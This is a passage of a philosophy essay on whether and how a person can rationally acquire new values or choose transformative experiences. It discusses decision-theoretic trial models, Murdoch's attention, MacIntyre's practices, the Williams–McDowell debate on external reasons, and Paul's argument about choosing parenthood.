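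### Where the 10 comes from

The result also depends on music being worth 10 to her once she loves it. If it were worth only 8, the original trial would yield 3.8, and she should not go. At a probability of 0.2, music has to be worth at least 9 to justify going.

As in her choice between music and psychology, she cannot get this figure from her enjoyment today, and L. A. Paul objects that for some experiences, a person cannot know such utilities in advance. She cannot simply ask music lovers for it either, because one of them might say "10" and mean much less by it than she would. A utility scale has no natural zero or unit, just as the same temperature is 20 in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit. This does not matter as long as she compares options by a single set of tastes. But here she needs a common scale to compare an evening at a concert, as it would be if she loved music, with an evening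 of films, as it is now.

Gambles are a standard way to put such values on one scale. With unloved music at 0 and films at 4, a value of 10 means that she would be just willing to give up a certain evening of films for a 40% chance of hearing a concert as someone who loves it and a 60% chance of hearing it bored. She could probably say something about this gamble, because she partly grasps music and may remember a piece that moved her. But she might only be able to say that the chance of loving the concert would have to be between 30% and 60%, which would put her value for music between about 6.7 and 13.3. The trial is worthwhile at the top of this range but not at the bottom.

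Even a precise answer would show only what she prefers now. As a music lover she might answer differently, and she might also find films dull, so they would no longer be worth 4. Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the utilities of a person's present and future selves, which also requires a common scale. Adaptive utility avoids the issue by assuming that she has had the same tastes all along. That is plausible for someone trying a new detergent, who knows she wants clean clothes and bright colours and only has to find out which brand provides them. It is much less plausible for a student whose tastes the class is meant to change.

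### Possibilities missing from the list

The trial calculation lists only two outcomes, loving music and not loving it. When Callard began her doctorate in classics, she had no reason to think about feeling grateful to ancient scribes, so that outcome was probably missing from her list. Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a possibility that was missing from one's list, whereas ordinary learning only changes the probabilities of those already on it. According to Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), awareness growth always takes a person by surprise, and she has no control over which possibilities she is aware of at a given time.

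She can still plan for surprises in a general way. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, review several proposed rules for doing so. Richard Bradley's is that possibilities already on the list should keep their relative odds. If the student thought that boredom was four times as likely as love, she should still think so after it occurs to her that she might become fascinated by the history of instruments instead. Steele and Stefánsson add two principles about what she should expect beforehand:

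- Awareness reflection: her present probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have once her awareness has grown.
- Preference awareness reflection: she should not expect her ranking of the options to change.

The principle about preferences makes sense in simple cases, though it sounds odd. Suppose a traveller is sure that a friend who knows the city would mention things she hasn't thought of, and that after hearing them she would prefer the hotel by the station. She should prefer that hotel already, even though she can't say what is good about it.

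The music student hopes to rank concerts above films by the summer, and if she is optimistic, she expects to. The principle would require her to give up this expectation or rank concerts above films today. If she already ranked them that way, she would have much less left to acquire, and we would face the dilemma again. I think her case differs from the traveller's because she expects the class to change her standards, whereas the traveller will judge hotels by the same standards after talking to her friend as before.

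### Refining a value before acting on it

London and Mohseni ask whether people should try to clarify their values before acting on them. They imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and prepare to fight over it. Each thinks any gain for one is a loss for the other. When the two talk, they learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Divide the orange" had covered several different divisions, including one that gives both of them what they want.

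The formal model follows the same idea. An agent takes her best current option, *A*, and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out, which will turn out to have utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂. Let *q* be the probability that she would carry out *A* in the first way. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions. One is a reflection principle, by which her present valuation of *A* equals the valuation she expects to have after thinking it over:

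$$U_0(A) = E[\,q u_1 + (1-q) u_2\,]$$

The other is that she thinks there is some chance that *u*₁ and *u*₂ will differ. If refining her options is free, it follows that

$$E[V_1] > V_0$$

where *V*₀ is the value of her best option before refinement and *V*₁ is its value afterwards. As in Good's proof, the reason is that choosing the better of two things beats settling for their average. Suppose that someone who already likes music rates an evening at a concert at 5. On reflection, she distinguishes symphonies from chamber music and expects one to be worth 8 to her and the other 2, though she can't yet say which. Left to chance, she would get 5 on average. Once she has worked out which she prefers, she can have 8.

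Since reflection takes time, London and Mohseni also consider subtracting a fixed amount for each refinement. If the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as that amount. With gains of 3, 1 and 0.2 and 0.5 subtracted each time, she should refine twice and stop, for a net gain of 3.

They extend the result to conflicts between values. A person torn between honesty and compassion may not know how much of one to trade for the other. If she looks more closely at what she could say, and when, she may find an option that is better on both counts and avoid having to make the trade. They also show that two bargainers can both expect to gain from refinement, as the arborist and the baker did, if there is some chance they care about different parts of what they are dividing.

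London and Mohseni conclude that people should treat their utility functions as provisional and refine them before maximizing anything. An aspirant would agree, but London and Mohseni model only the "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses", such as the arborist's existing desire for seeds, and they say explicitly that they are not modelling transformed preferences.

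The music student cannot easily apply their theorem. She might split "take the class" into "take the class and come to love music" and "take the class and stay bored", but the theorem's gain comes from choosing between the finer options, and she cannot simply choose the better one. The reflection principle is a problem too. Suppose that a concert is worth 1 to her tonight, and that she gives herself a 0.4 chance of valuing it at 10 after the class and otherwise expects no change. To satisfy the principle, she would have to value it now at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. She might accept this as a measure of how much concerts are worth pursuing, even though she doesn't enjoy them yet. But most of the 4.6 comes from the 10, which she still has no good way to check.

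### How much the student needs to know

The models work well for people who have a standard but lack skill, information or a clear view of their options. Callard in Hungary is an example. She valued hospitality, and she could have treated learning to enjoy meat as an investment, tried one dish to see how bad it was, or thought harder about what a good guest has to do. Much of what people call acquiring a taste is probably like this and needs no special theory.

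For a student who lacks the standard, the models can still be useful, because she does not always need an exact figure. If a trial costs *c* and she has a probability *p* of loving music, it is worth going as long as music, once she loved it, would be worth at least

$$4 + \frac{c}{p}$$

At a cost of 1 and a probability of 0.2, music has to be worth 9, the value she was unsure about. If a friend has a spare ticket for a concert on her way home and the cost falls to 0.1, music has to be worth only 4.5, well below the bottom of her range. She can then go without knowing what music would be worth to her, as long as she is confident it would be a bit better than films.

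The more time and effort a trial takes, the more a person needs to know before starting it. Callard spent years on Greek prose before she saw much of what classics had to offer, and a short trial could hardly have shown it to her. To justify those years by this formula, she would have had to assign a high value to the life of a classicist, or a good chance to coming to love it, when she could say only that she hoped for a fulfilling life.

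## Goods judged from inside and reasons beyond present desires, 1970 to 2009

In the economists' models, a person decides whether to start something by putting a value on where it may lead. Iris Murdoch, a novelist and Oxford philosopher, thought that people's values often change while they are paying attention to something, without making a choice. Her best-known example is in *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay published in The Yale Review and reprinted in her book *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970).

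### Looking again

Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* reprints Murdoch's example of a mother, M, who dislikes her daughter-in-law, D. M finds D good-hearted but unpolished and lacking in dignity, and feels that her son has married beneath him, though she always behaves beautifully towards D. Murdoch then supposes that D has moved abroad or died, so that any change must take place in M's mind. M could nurse her grievance for the rest of her life, but she suspects that she is snobbish and old-fashioned, and knows that she is jealous, so she decides to look again. As she thinks about D, she slowly comes to see her as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish.

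M never chooses to admire D. She can decide to look again, but what she sees is not up to her. Mockingbird's *Iris Murdoch and the Freedom of Attention* quotes Murdoch as saying that people cannot suddenly alter what they see, and so cannot suddenly alter what they desire. Murdoch calls this patient and fair-minded looking "attention", and it works gradually and mostly unnoticed. If it goes well, a person sees what the situation calls for and has little left to choose.

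Murdoch thinks M has found out something about D. She was writing against philosophers who treated "good" as a label that each person applies to the world by an act of will. On their view, M has only changed the label she applies to D.

M fully understands her reason for looking again, because she already values fairness. So far this is self-cultivation. But she learned to prize spontaneity from D, and could not have learned it from valuing fairness alone. An old value can therefore give someone a reason to pay attention, and attention can lead her to a new value. The same may be true of the music student. If she respects her friends' judgment, she already has a reason to listen as carefully as she can to the music they love, even though she cannot know from that respect what she will hear in it.

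M might also be fooling herself, perhaps because she can't bear to think that her son made a mistake. Murdoch admits that some observers would say so, but replies that she is imagining a case in which they would be wrong. According to *Iris Murdoch*, a study from Cambridge University Press, Murdoch identifies goodness with the ability to see people undistorted by what one fears or expects. That explains the difference between attention and fantasy, but M may not be able to tell which of them has changed her mind, since a kind illusion is as comfortable as a kind insight.

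### Chess for sweets

M can revise her view of D by reflection alone, but nobody can discover what is good about chess just by thinking about it. In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't particularly want to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another fifty cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. While candy is her only reason to play, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes she will eventually find new reasons in the game itself, in its analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity, and if she cheats then, she will be defeating only herself.

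Candy is an external good of chess, as money and fame are for adults, because there are always other ways to get it. The child later finds an internal good, which people can have and properly judge only by taking part. MacIntyre calls it internal both because people can describe it only in terms of chess or a very similar game and because they can recognize it only through the experience of playing.

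Internal goods belong to what MacIntyre calls practices, which are complex, cooperative and socially established activities with their own standards of excellence. People achieve a practice's internal goods by trying to meet its standards, and over time they extend both their abilities and their ideas of what the activity is for. MacIntyre counts chess, architecture and farming as practices, but not tic-tac-toe, bricklaying or planting turnips.

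In MacIntyre's account of portrait painting, medieval painters made a saint's face an icon, and nobody asked whether it looked like the saint. Some fifteenth-century painters sought likeness instead. Rembrandt later painted likenesses that were also icons, of a kind nobody could have conceived of earlier. So even the masters of a practice may have only a partial grasp of the goods they are working towards. MacIntyre adds that a painter discovers another internal good besides fine pictures, the life of a painter.

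A beginner has to accept the standards of a practice before she can judge them. MacIntyre says that a new listener who won't admit that he can't yet judge music correctly will never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets. A student who treats her present taste as the measure will count her boredom against Bartók and have no reason to go on. Allowing that the fault may be hers gives her a reason to listen again and listen differently, which is the only way to change what she hears. The standards are open to criticism, but useful criticism comes from people who have learned enough to make it. Because some people hear better than others, MacIntyre thinks tastes are a proper subject of dispute. He sums up this view as "de gustibus est disputandum," removing the "non" from the saying that Stigler and Becker used as their title.

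This is good advice for someone who has already settled on Bartók, but like Aristotle's account, it leaves an adult to find her own reason for choosing music. The chess child avoids the problem because an adult gives her candy to play, which is a reason she fully understands, and she finds the better reason while playing. But she isn't an aspirant when she starts, because she is only trying to get candy, while MacIntyre hopes that she will come to love chess.

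### A craft with victims

The same story can be told about a young man who joins a gang that cheats pensioners out of their savings by telephone. He joins for the money, but after a few months he becomes absorbed in the work. He learns to hear hesitation in a stranger's voice and to improvise when a suspicious daughter picks up the phone. He accepts correction from older members, looks down on colleagues who read from a script, and would turn down easier money elsewhere. If only participants can judge internal goods, the pensioners' families seem unqualified to criticize the goods he has found in this work.

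MacIntyre argues that nobody can achieve the goods of a practice without justice, courage and honesty. People who care about excellence have to give credit where it is due, take risks, and listen honestly to criticism of their failings. The swindlers can do all of this among themselves. MacIntyre also says that when someone advances a practice, as Turner did in painting seascapes, everyone who takes part in it gains. The pensioners do not take part, so this claim does not cover them.

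Elsewhere in *After Virtue*, MacIntyre allows that some practices may simply be evil, though he doubts it. He also judges practices by their place in a whole human life and in a moral tradition, so much of the judgment has to come from outside the practice. He could reply more simply that outsiders can often see the harms of a craft even when they can't judge its goods. An outsider may be unable to tell whether the young man handled a call brilliantly, but a woman who has lost her savings needs no experience of fraud to know what the call cost her.

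### Williams's argument

The chess child ends up with a reason to play well that she did not notice at the start, which leaves open whether she had that reason before she cared about the game. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) argues that people have only internal reasons, meaning reasons they could reach by sound deliberation from their present motivations. An external reason would apply to a person even if nothing in her motivations led to it.

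His example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a story by Henry James. All of Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army too. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say there is a reason for him to enlist, and they would not take it back if they learned that nothing he cares about could lead him to do so. They would be claiming that he has an external reason.

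Williams counts desires, loyalties, long-term projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to judge things good or bad among a person's motivations, and none of these need be selfish. He also corrects them for factual mistakes. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. People can also have reasons they don't know about because they are ignorant of some fact.

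Sound deliberation includes more than finding the means to an end. It can consist in

- looking for the most convenient or pleasant way to get what one wants,
- arranging one's aims in time so that they do not conflict,
- deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and
- imagining what something would really be like, which can create a desire or destroy one.

With these definitions, the argument against external reasons runs roughly as follows:

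1. If something is a reason for a person to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain his action.
2. Only something that motivates him can explain what he does intentionally.
3. An external reason is supposed to hold whatever his motivations are, so it cannot explain his action by itself. He would have to believe that he had it.
4. If he was not motivated before, coming to believe this must give him a new motivation. And he must come to believe it by considering the matter correctly, since a stirring speech from his family could produce the same belief without showing that it was true.
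5. Considering the matter correctly means deliberating rationally.
6. Deliberation has to start from the motivations he already has. If he can reach the new motivation from them, he had an internal reason all along. If he cannot, no rational deliberation will lead him to it.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else. Owen's relatives may tell him that he is selfish, or that things would be nicer if he enlisted, but Williams thinks they are bluffing when they suggest that he is irrational. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* argues that readers have widely misunderstood the argument. It distinguishes four versions of the usual reading, finds weaknesses in all of them, and proposes a different reading. The steps above follow the usual reading, which matters most for the later debate.

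If Williams is right, the music student has a reason to pursue music only if she can reach that conclusion by reasoning from what already motivates her, which makes the dilemma about new values stricter.

Williams does leave room for the music student to acquire new motivations. He says that a person's motivations change as she deliberates, and that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. If she remembers a piece that once moved her, she may be able to imagine hearing more in it and come to want that. He also mentions people who trust an authority's word that there is a reason to act, without knowing what the reason is. The student does much the same in her first weeks. But Williams calls such cases secondary. In the basic case, a person acts because of some definite consideration, and people who love music can state the student's consideration much better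 than she can. When they tell her that she has every reason to persevere, Williams would probably take them to be making an optimistic claim about her present motivations. People make a similar claim when they tell a man who says he doesn't care about his health that he has reason to take his medicine, because they assume that at some level he wants to be well. Callard later answers Williams that a person can act on an imperfect version of a reason she does not yet fully grasp.

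Williams has to say that the swindler has a reason to make the next call, because the swindler loves the work. He might lose this reason if he learned that the banks do not refund his victims, or if he imagined what it is like to be one of them. But suppose he knows all this and does not care. On Williams's view, people can rightly call him cruel, but they cannot truthfully say that he has a reason to stop.

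### Conversion

John McDowell thinks Williams goes wrong at the fifth step. McDowell was among the philosophers who drew on Murdoch from the late 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, and her influence shows in his reply. In *Might there be external reasons?*, McDowell (1995) agrees that a person who comes to believe in an external reason must come to see the matter correctly, but he denies that she has to get there by deliberating. A good upbringing gets people to see correctly, as Aristotle held, and a child does not reason her way through her upbringing. Argument may be unable to persuade an adult whose upbringing failed, since it could only start from motivations that do not lead to the correct view. Something like a religious conversion might still change her mind. She would then see a reason that had been there all along, even though no sound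 reasoning connected her old motivations with her new ones.

Owen's family could say the same about the stirring speech. McDowell answers that a conversion, unlike mere persuasion, improves a person by leading her to see things as they are. He does not think anyone can draw this distinction without relying on views about what is really worth doing.

Williams replied in the volume that contains McDowell's essay. He objected that McDowell's account turns the claim that a person has a reason into a claim about what someone with the right outlook would do. Williams thought this was a poor guide to what the person himself has reason to do, because he has to take his own faults into account. A man who knows that he can't stop after one glass has good reason to stay away from a party with plenty to drink, even though a temperate man could safely go.

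The music student is an awkward case for McDowell. Because she doesn't love music yet, she has reasons that a music lover lacks, such as a reason to pinch herself during the slow movement or to promise herself chocolate at the end of it. A defender of McDowell can ask instead what a music lover would advise her to do, given how she is now, and this seems a fair repair. Williams would then ask why the advice gives the student a reason if nothing she cares about inclines her to take it.

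In *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External reasons and ethical life", 2024), Wang Huaping sides with McDowell. He argues that conversion is a psychological mechanism distinct from deliberation, and that the beliefs about reasons it produces can by themselves move a person to act. After a conversion, she can recognize that facts about value in the world are reasons for her. This helps show how an external reason could explain an action. It doesn't help much with telling good conversions from bad ones, because a false belief produced by conversion could move a person just as strongly as a true one.

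McDowell, unlike Williams, can say that the swindler has a reason to stop and fails to see it. Most people would probably want to say this. But the swindler's change feels to him like an awakening, and McDowell can call it corruption only from a point of view the swindler no longer shares. McDowell tells us what makes a conversion good, but someone wondering whether to put herself in the hands of a teacher, or of a gang, needs to know in advance whether her conversion will be a good one.

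### Activities that clarify their own point

McDowell's convert moves from one outlook to another in a way that reasoning cannot explain. Talbot Brewer's *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009) describes a more gradual change. People value what Brewer calls dialectical activities for their own sake, but they cannot see clearly at first what is good about them and find out by engaging in them. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his main examples as love and friendship, conversation, philosophy, and making and appreciating art.

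Brewer describes someone who takes up philosophy because she has an "intimation" of something good in it. Her first clumsy attempts give her a slightly better idea of what that good is, and so of how to do philosophy well. She can then do it a little better, which brings out more of the good for her to see. Brewer takes this pattern from early Christian writers such as Gregory of Nyssa, who thought that to long for God is to long to understand something one can never fully understand. He argues that the pattern is just as common in ordinary life. Friends, for example, treat each other's words and actions as clues to what is worth doing and being, and they revise their ideas of a good life as they go.

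Brewer thinks that most modern moral philosophers cannot account for such activities because they assume that every action gets its point from the state of affairs it is meant to bring about, and so treat a desire as a desire that something be the case. Expected utility theory, which scores outcomes, fits this description well. For Brewer, someone who wants to philosophize is drawn to philosophy's ideals more than she wants it to be true that she philosophizes. On this account, it matters whether anything in the music draws the music student, and her daydream about the concert hall is irrelevant.

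This partly meets Williams's demand. An intimation is already one of her motivations, so she has an internal reason to begin, though what attracts her may be much richer than she can see. At the outset she needs to justify only the next hour of listening, not her whole future love of music, and after that hour she will have a little more to go on. Callard's years at Berkeley seem to have gone this way.

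The reviewer worries that Brewer's account of desire leaves out too much. A person who loves philosophy may want to write a paper, and writing it satisfies that desire. If desires only express appreciation, it is hard to see how anyone could set herself a goal and then reach it or fall short. This matters for aspirants because they have practical decisions to make. The music student must enrol by a deadline, give up her psychology class, and decide at some point whether she has tried for long enough. Brewer gives a better explanation of what keeps her listening than of how she should make these decisions. He also has less to offer someone like the chess child, who at first finds nothing attractive in the game.

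Worthless activities can have the same structure. A woman who takes up astrology finds her first chart suggestive. As she studies, she notices more in each chart, learns why the experts prefer one reading to another, and gets better at giving readings. Each session makes the next one more rewarding. But the planets do not shape people's characters, so she is elaborating a false belief. Brewer can say that her activity is not really dialectical because the good she glimpsed in it is not there, or that she has found some other good, such as the company of people who like to talk about their lives. Either may be true, but she could find out only by using evidence from outside astrology, for example by checking whether people can tell their own charts from a stranger's.

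The swindler needs a different check, and Murdoch's example suggests one. He listens to his victims closely, but only for what he can use. If he thought about a pensioner even once as M thought about D, setting aside his interest in her money, he might find the next call hard to make. He would have to want to look at her this way, but he would not need skill in fraud or a new theory of reasons.

The music student cannot use this check, because string quartets don't harm anyone. She also has no simple prediction to test. She can compare music with things she already knows how to judge, and she can ask people who have spent years on it, though most of them are people who liked it enough to continue.

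## Whether an unfamiliar life can be chosen rationally, 2006 to 2020

A student who finds string quartets dull can drop the class, but a new mother cannot stop being a mother, and she had no way to try out life with her own child beforehand. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul both argued that the usual methods of rational decision cannot handle choices like hers, Ullmann-Margalit because such a choice changes the person who makes it, and Paul mainly because nobody can know in advance what they are choosing.

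### Big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision (the example is from Oxford University Press, 2021). The shopper has no reason to prefer any of the boxes, so she just picks one. Choosing between two flats is a middle-sized decision, and the theory suits it well because she knows what she wants. In a big decision, her choice may change what she wants.

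Ullmann-Margalit calls making such a decision "opting", and gives it four marks:

- It transforms the person's core beliefs and desires.
- She cannot undo it.
- She makes it in full awareness of what kind of choice it is.
- The option she turned down casts a lingering shadow over her life.

A woman who emigrates may be opting in this sense. Decades later, she still compares her life with the one she would have had at home.

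People can also change this deeply by converting or drifting. A conversion tends to happen to a person before he has weighed his old life against the new one, as Saul's did on the road to Damascus. Ullmann-Margalit adds that people also convert to and from secular beliefs such as communism. The people McDowell describes as coming to see a reason they could not have reached by argument are converts too. Someone who drifts might take a temporary job abroad, renew the contract, rent a bigger flat, and notice after ten years that she has emigrated. Each step may have been sensible, though she never decided to change her life.

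Decision theory judges a choice by the beliefs and desires of the person who makes it. Ullmann-Margalit calls the person before opting Old Person and the person after it New Person. If opting replaces many of the person's beliefs and desires, the two have different bases for judging whether the choice was rational. She had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He had a child anyway, became just as boring, and was happy. As New Person he approves of what he has become, though as Old Person he disapproved of it. Ullmann-Margalit asks who is in a position to say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf. She uses the term "personality identity" to avoid suggesting that he is literally another man.

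Old Person and New Person may have more in common than this suggests. The man presumably wanted to be happy both before and after he had a child, so he could have counted his friends' happiness as a reason to become a parent too. The problem is hardest when the two share no standard relevant to the choice, and it is unclear how often that happens.

### Paul's argument

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) describes a couple who are healthy, solvent and undecided about children. They imagine what having a child would be like, compare it with remaining childless, and choose whichever seems better. Guides for prospective parents often recommend something similar. Paul argues that this is not a rational way to decide, whichever option they choose. The paper was available online by 2013, and she developed the argument in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014).

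She relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that before leaving, Mary cannot tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how intensely. Paul thinks that people without children are in the same position with regard to parenthood. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

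1. A person cannot know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one.
2. What having a child would be worth to her depends mainly on what it would be like for her.
3. If she does not know what it would be like, she has no rational way to put even a rough value on it.
4. To choose rationally between having a child and remaining childless, she needs at least a rough value for each.
5. So if she decides by what she thinks having a child would be like, she cannot decide rationally.

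Paul's book opens with the choice of whether to become a vampire. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) discusses passages in which friends who have become vampires say they are happy. But a new vampire might find that she can't stand chicken blood and craves human blood, which polite vampires frown on. Paul also imagines a neighbour, a vegetarian who practised Buddhism and yoga until a vampire bit her against her will. She now says she loves being a vampire.

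The chicken blood example illustrates missing knowledge, and the neighbour example illustrates a change in core preferences. People can face either problem without the other. Tasting Vegemite, the salty Australian spread, teaches a person something she could not learn from a description, but hardly changes her. The man with the boring friends foresaw quite accurately how he would change, but still had to decide whose opinion of the change should count. A transformative experience, in Paul's sense, involves both problems. The numbered argument uses only the missing knowledge, although Paul thinks this lack of knowledge matters much more when the choice may also change who a person is.

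### What Paul denies and what she allows

Paul does not advise people for or against having children, and she doesn't think parents should regret their choice. She also accepts that a couple may guess the value of parenthood correctly. But they would have no way to tell a correct guess from a wrong one, like a traveller who has only a true opinion about the road to Larisa.

Paul denies that rules for choosing under ignorance would help. One such rule, maximin, recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A cautious diner follows it when she orders steak at an unfamiliar restaurant instead of an odd-sounding seafood dish. She can apply the rule because she has eaten good and bad seafood before. A visitor who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but Paul says she doesn't know how delicious or disgusting it might be.

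Some decision theorists reply that people don't need to find out such values before choosing. Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, that many economists treat utilities as a summary of a person's preferences. On their view, a couple can rationally have a child as long as their preferences are consistent. This may be a good defence of couples who have already decided, but it doesn't help undecided couples choose.

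Prospective parents could instead ignore their own expectations and follow the statistics. Paul cites surveys in which no group of parents reports better emotional well-being than people without children, though she calls the evidence mixed. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, staying childless because of such figures. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally would be treating her own feelings as irrelevant. Prospective parents therefore seem to have to choose between deciding rationally and consulting their own hopes.

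Paul accepts that people can rationally choose whether to have children for reasons that do not depend on what parenthood is like. A farmer may want more hands to work the land, and a king may want an heir. Moral reasons could also count. But she warns that the experience may turn out so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. She also concludes that grief at infertility is not rational when it rests on imagined experience, a conclusion Callard disputes.

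In her book, Paul proposes choosing for the sake of discovery. The prospective parent asks whether she wants to find out what having a child is like, whether it turns out well or badly. Paul thinks she can answer this rationally. Villiger reports three objections:

- If the experience can swamp every other consideration, Paul has to explain why it cannot swamp the value of discovery too.
- If the value of discovery lies in how the discovery feels, nobody can know it beforehand. If it lies elsewhere, it is one more consideration like the farmer's.
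- A person choosing between two unfamiliar lives would discover something in either.

*Choosing to be changed* adds that someone who chooses only for the sake of discovery overlooks moral reasons and her practical identity. Curiosity seems a good reason to try Vegemite, but it is a much worse reason to have a child, because the choice also affects the child.

### How much the experience counts

Paul's second premise is partly a claim about what people care about. In *Transformative Decisions*, Reuter and Messerli (2018) tested it in a series of studies by asking people how important various considerations were. What an outcome would be like was one consideration among many, and often a minor one. The vampire case was the only one in which people rated discovery as most important.

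To show why this matters, Reuter and Messerli imagine a woman who gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, money 0.35, and what having a child would be like 0.25. She scores each option from 0 to 1 on each consideration, with the two scores adding up to 1. Her partner badly wants a child, so having one scores 1 and remaining childless 0. Money favours neither, so both score 0.5. If *v* is the unknown score for what having a child would be like, the totals are

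$$U(\text{child}) = 0.4 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.25v = 0.575 + 0.25v$$

$$U(\text{no child}) = 0.4 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.25(1 - v) = 0.425 - 0.25v$$

Having a child is the better option even if *v* is 0, so she can choose without knowing *v*. If she gave the experience a weight of 0.5 and the other two considerations 0.25 each, having a child would be better only if *v* were above 0.25, so she would again need to know *v* to choose.

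The model works by limiting how much the experience can matter. Paul can answer that the woman set the weight of 0.25 before she knew what was at stake. If she falls into a long depression after the birth, that weight may seem far too low. Villiger defends Paul by arguing that the unknown value can always outweigh the known ones. But if this possibility alone made a choice non-rational, hardly any choice would be rational. Dougherty and colleagues point out that accepting a first date might lead to parenthood, so the numbered argument would imply that people cannot decide rationally even about that. They report that Paul has since narrowed her interest to high-stakes choices.

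### Younger siblings, cats and grapes

Several critics reject the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that raising a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives a person some evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy argues that people can know what it is like from similar types of experience. Babysitting and raising a cat both have something in common with parenthood.

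Paul answers that babysitting teaches people how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but not what it is like to bear and raise a child of their own. She mentions the hormonal changes that new parents go through, which looking after a niece does not cause. She replies to Harman that if caring for a sibling was similar enough to parenthood, the transformation happened then, and becoming a parent later was not transformative for that person.

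This reply concedes that whether parenthood is transformative depends on what each person has already done, so Paul's argument may not apply to someone who brought up three brothers. It also suggests that a past experience is either similar enough to parenthood to show what it is like or no help at all. In an example from Dougherty and colleagues, a kindergarten teacher who enjoys caring for children partly grasps what he would value in parenthood, though he knows less about it than a parent does and much more than Mary knows about red.

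The Stanford Encyclopedia describes 2020 work by Samuel Zimmerman and Tomer Ullman on how people judge options they have never tried. They model a person's uncertainty about something new using what she knows about similar things. Someone who has never tasted a yellow grape can draw on her experience of red and green ones, and expect it not to be wildly different. If she rates green grapes 7 and red grapes 8, she might expect to rate a yellow one about 7.5. If all grapes are new to her, she can draw on other fruit. If she knows only apples, which she rates 9, and grapefruit, which she rates 2, she might expect about 5.5 but be much less sure. Zimmerman and Ullman conclude that people can make informed decisions about trying unfamiliar things.

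Their model describes a sensible way to choose fruit, but it is harder to say which familiar experience is most like parenthood. A woman who compares it with looking after her nephew may expect something very different from one who compares it with a demanding job. Eating a grape also doesn't change a person the way becoming a parent can. And having a method of guessing doesn't show that the guesses are accurate. The best evidence on their accuracy is a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which Villiger reports found people no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones. People may be bad at both, but then not knowing what an experience is like is not a special problem for big decisions.

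### Knowing the facts, and knowing oneself

Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, grants Paul's claims that nobody can know beforehand what parenthood is like and that the experience outweighs everything else. He argues that a prospective parent then only needs to know whether the experience will be good or bad overall, and that she can often form a reasonable expectation about this from facts about parenthood and herself.

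Sharadin's example is a "supertaster", a person with unusually many, unusually sensitive taste buds. Supertasters tend to dislike strong flavours, and Vegemite is very salty. A supertaster who knows these facts can expect to dislike Vegemite without knowing how it tastes. He thinks similar principles hold for parents. Researchers have linked depression in parents with emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and the parents of such children report more stress and lower well-being. A depressed woman therefore has some reason to expect that having a child now would go badly, though other facts about her may support the opposite expectation.

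Paul had anticipated this kind of appeal. She thinks the research is too crude to tell an individual which group of parents she would join, and that people who feel sure they know are fooling themselves. Sarah Moss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes, gives a hypothetical example in which half of all women describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't simply assume that her own chance is a half. Prospective parents may likewise differ from the average in ways nobody has measured.

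If parenthood changes a person's core preferences, facts about what she is like now may be a poor guide to how she will find it. Sharadin replies that these changes are themselves partly predictable, since selfish men who adopt puppies may become less selfish but do not become saints. This seems right, but even a reliable prediction that parenthood will be good would not be enough for her to decide, because remaining childless might be good too and she would need to know which was better for her.

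### Imagining one's way there

The philosopher Amy Kind thinks familiar and transformative experiences differ only in degree. A person can imagine babysitting for the first time. If her imagination is good enough, she can extend this to a weekend, then to a month, and eventually to parenthood. Nomy Arpaly blames bad imagination for much of what looks like a special kind of ignorance. Few people realize that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but they need only think about the length of the neck. Arpaly also describes families who disbelieve a depressed relative because they trust their own picture of depression more than the relative's account.

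Paul answers that imagining a longer stretch of babysitting doesn't show someone what parenthood is like, because people can simulate an experience only if they have already had one of that kind. Kind's account is more plausible for parenthood than for gaining a sense one has never had, because a person born deaf has no similar experience to start from. Even with parenthood, someone extending her experience step by step may feel confident, as Arpaly's families did, and not notice when she starts making things up.

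### The Mystery Closet

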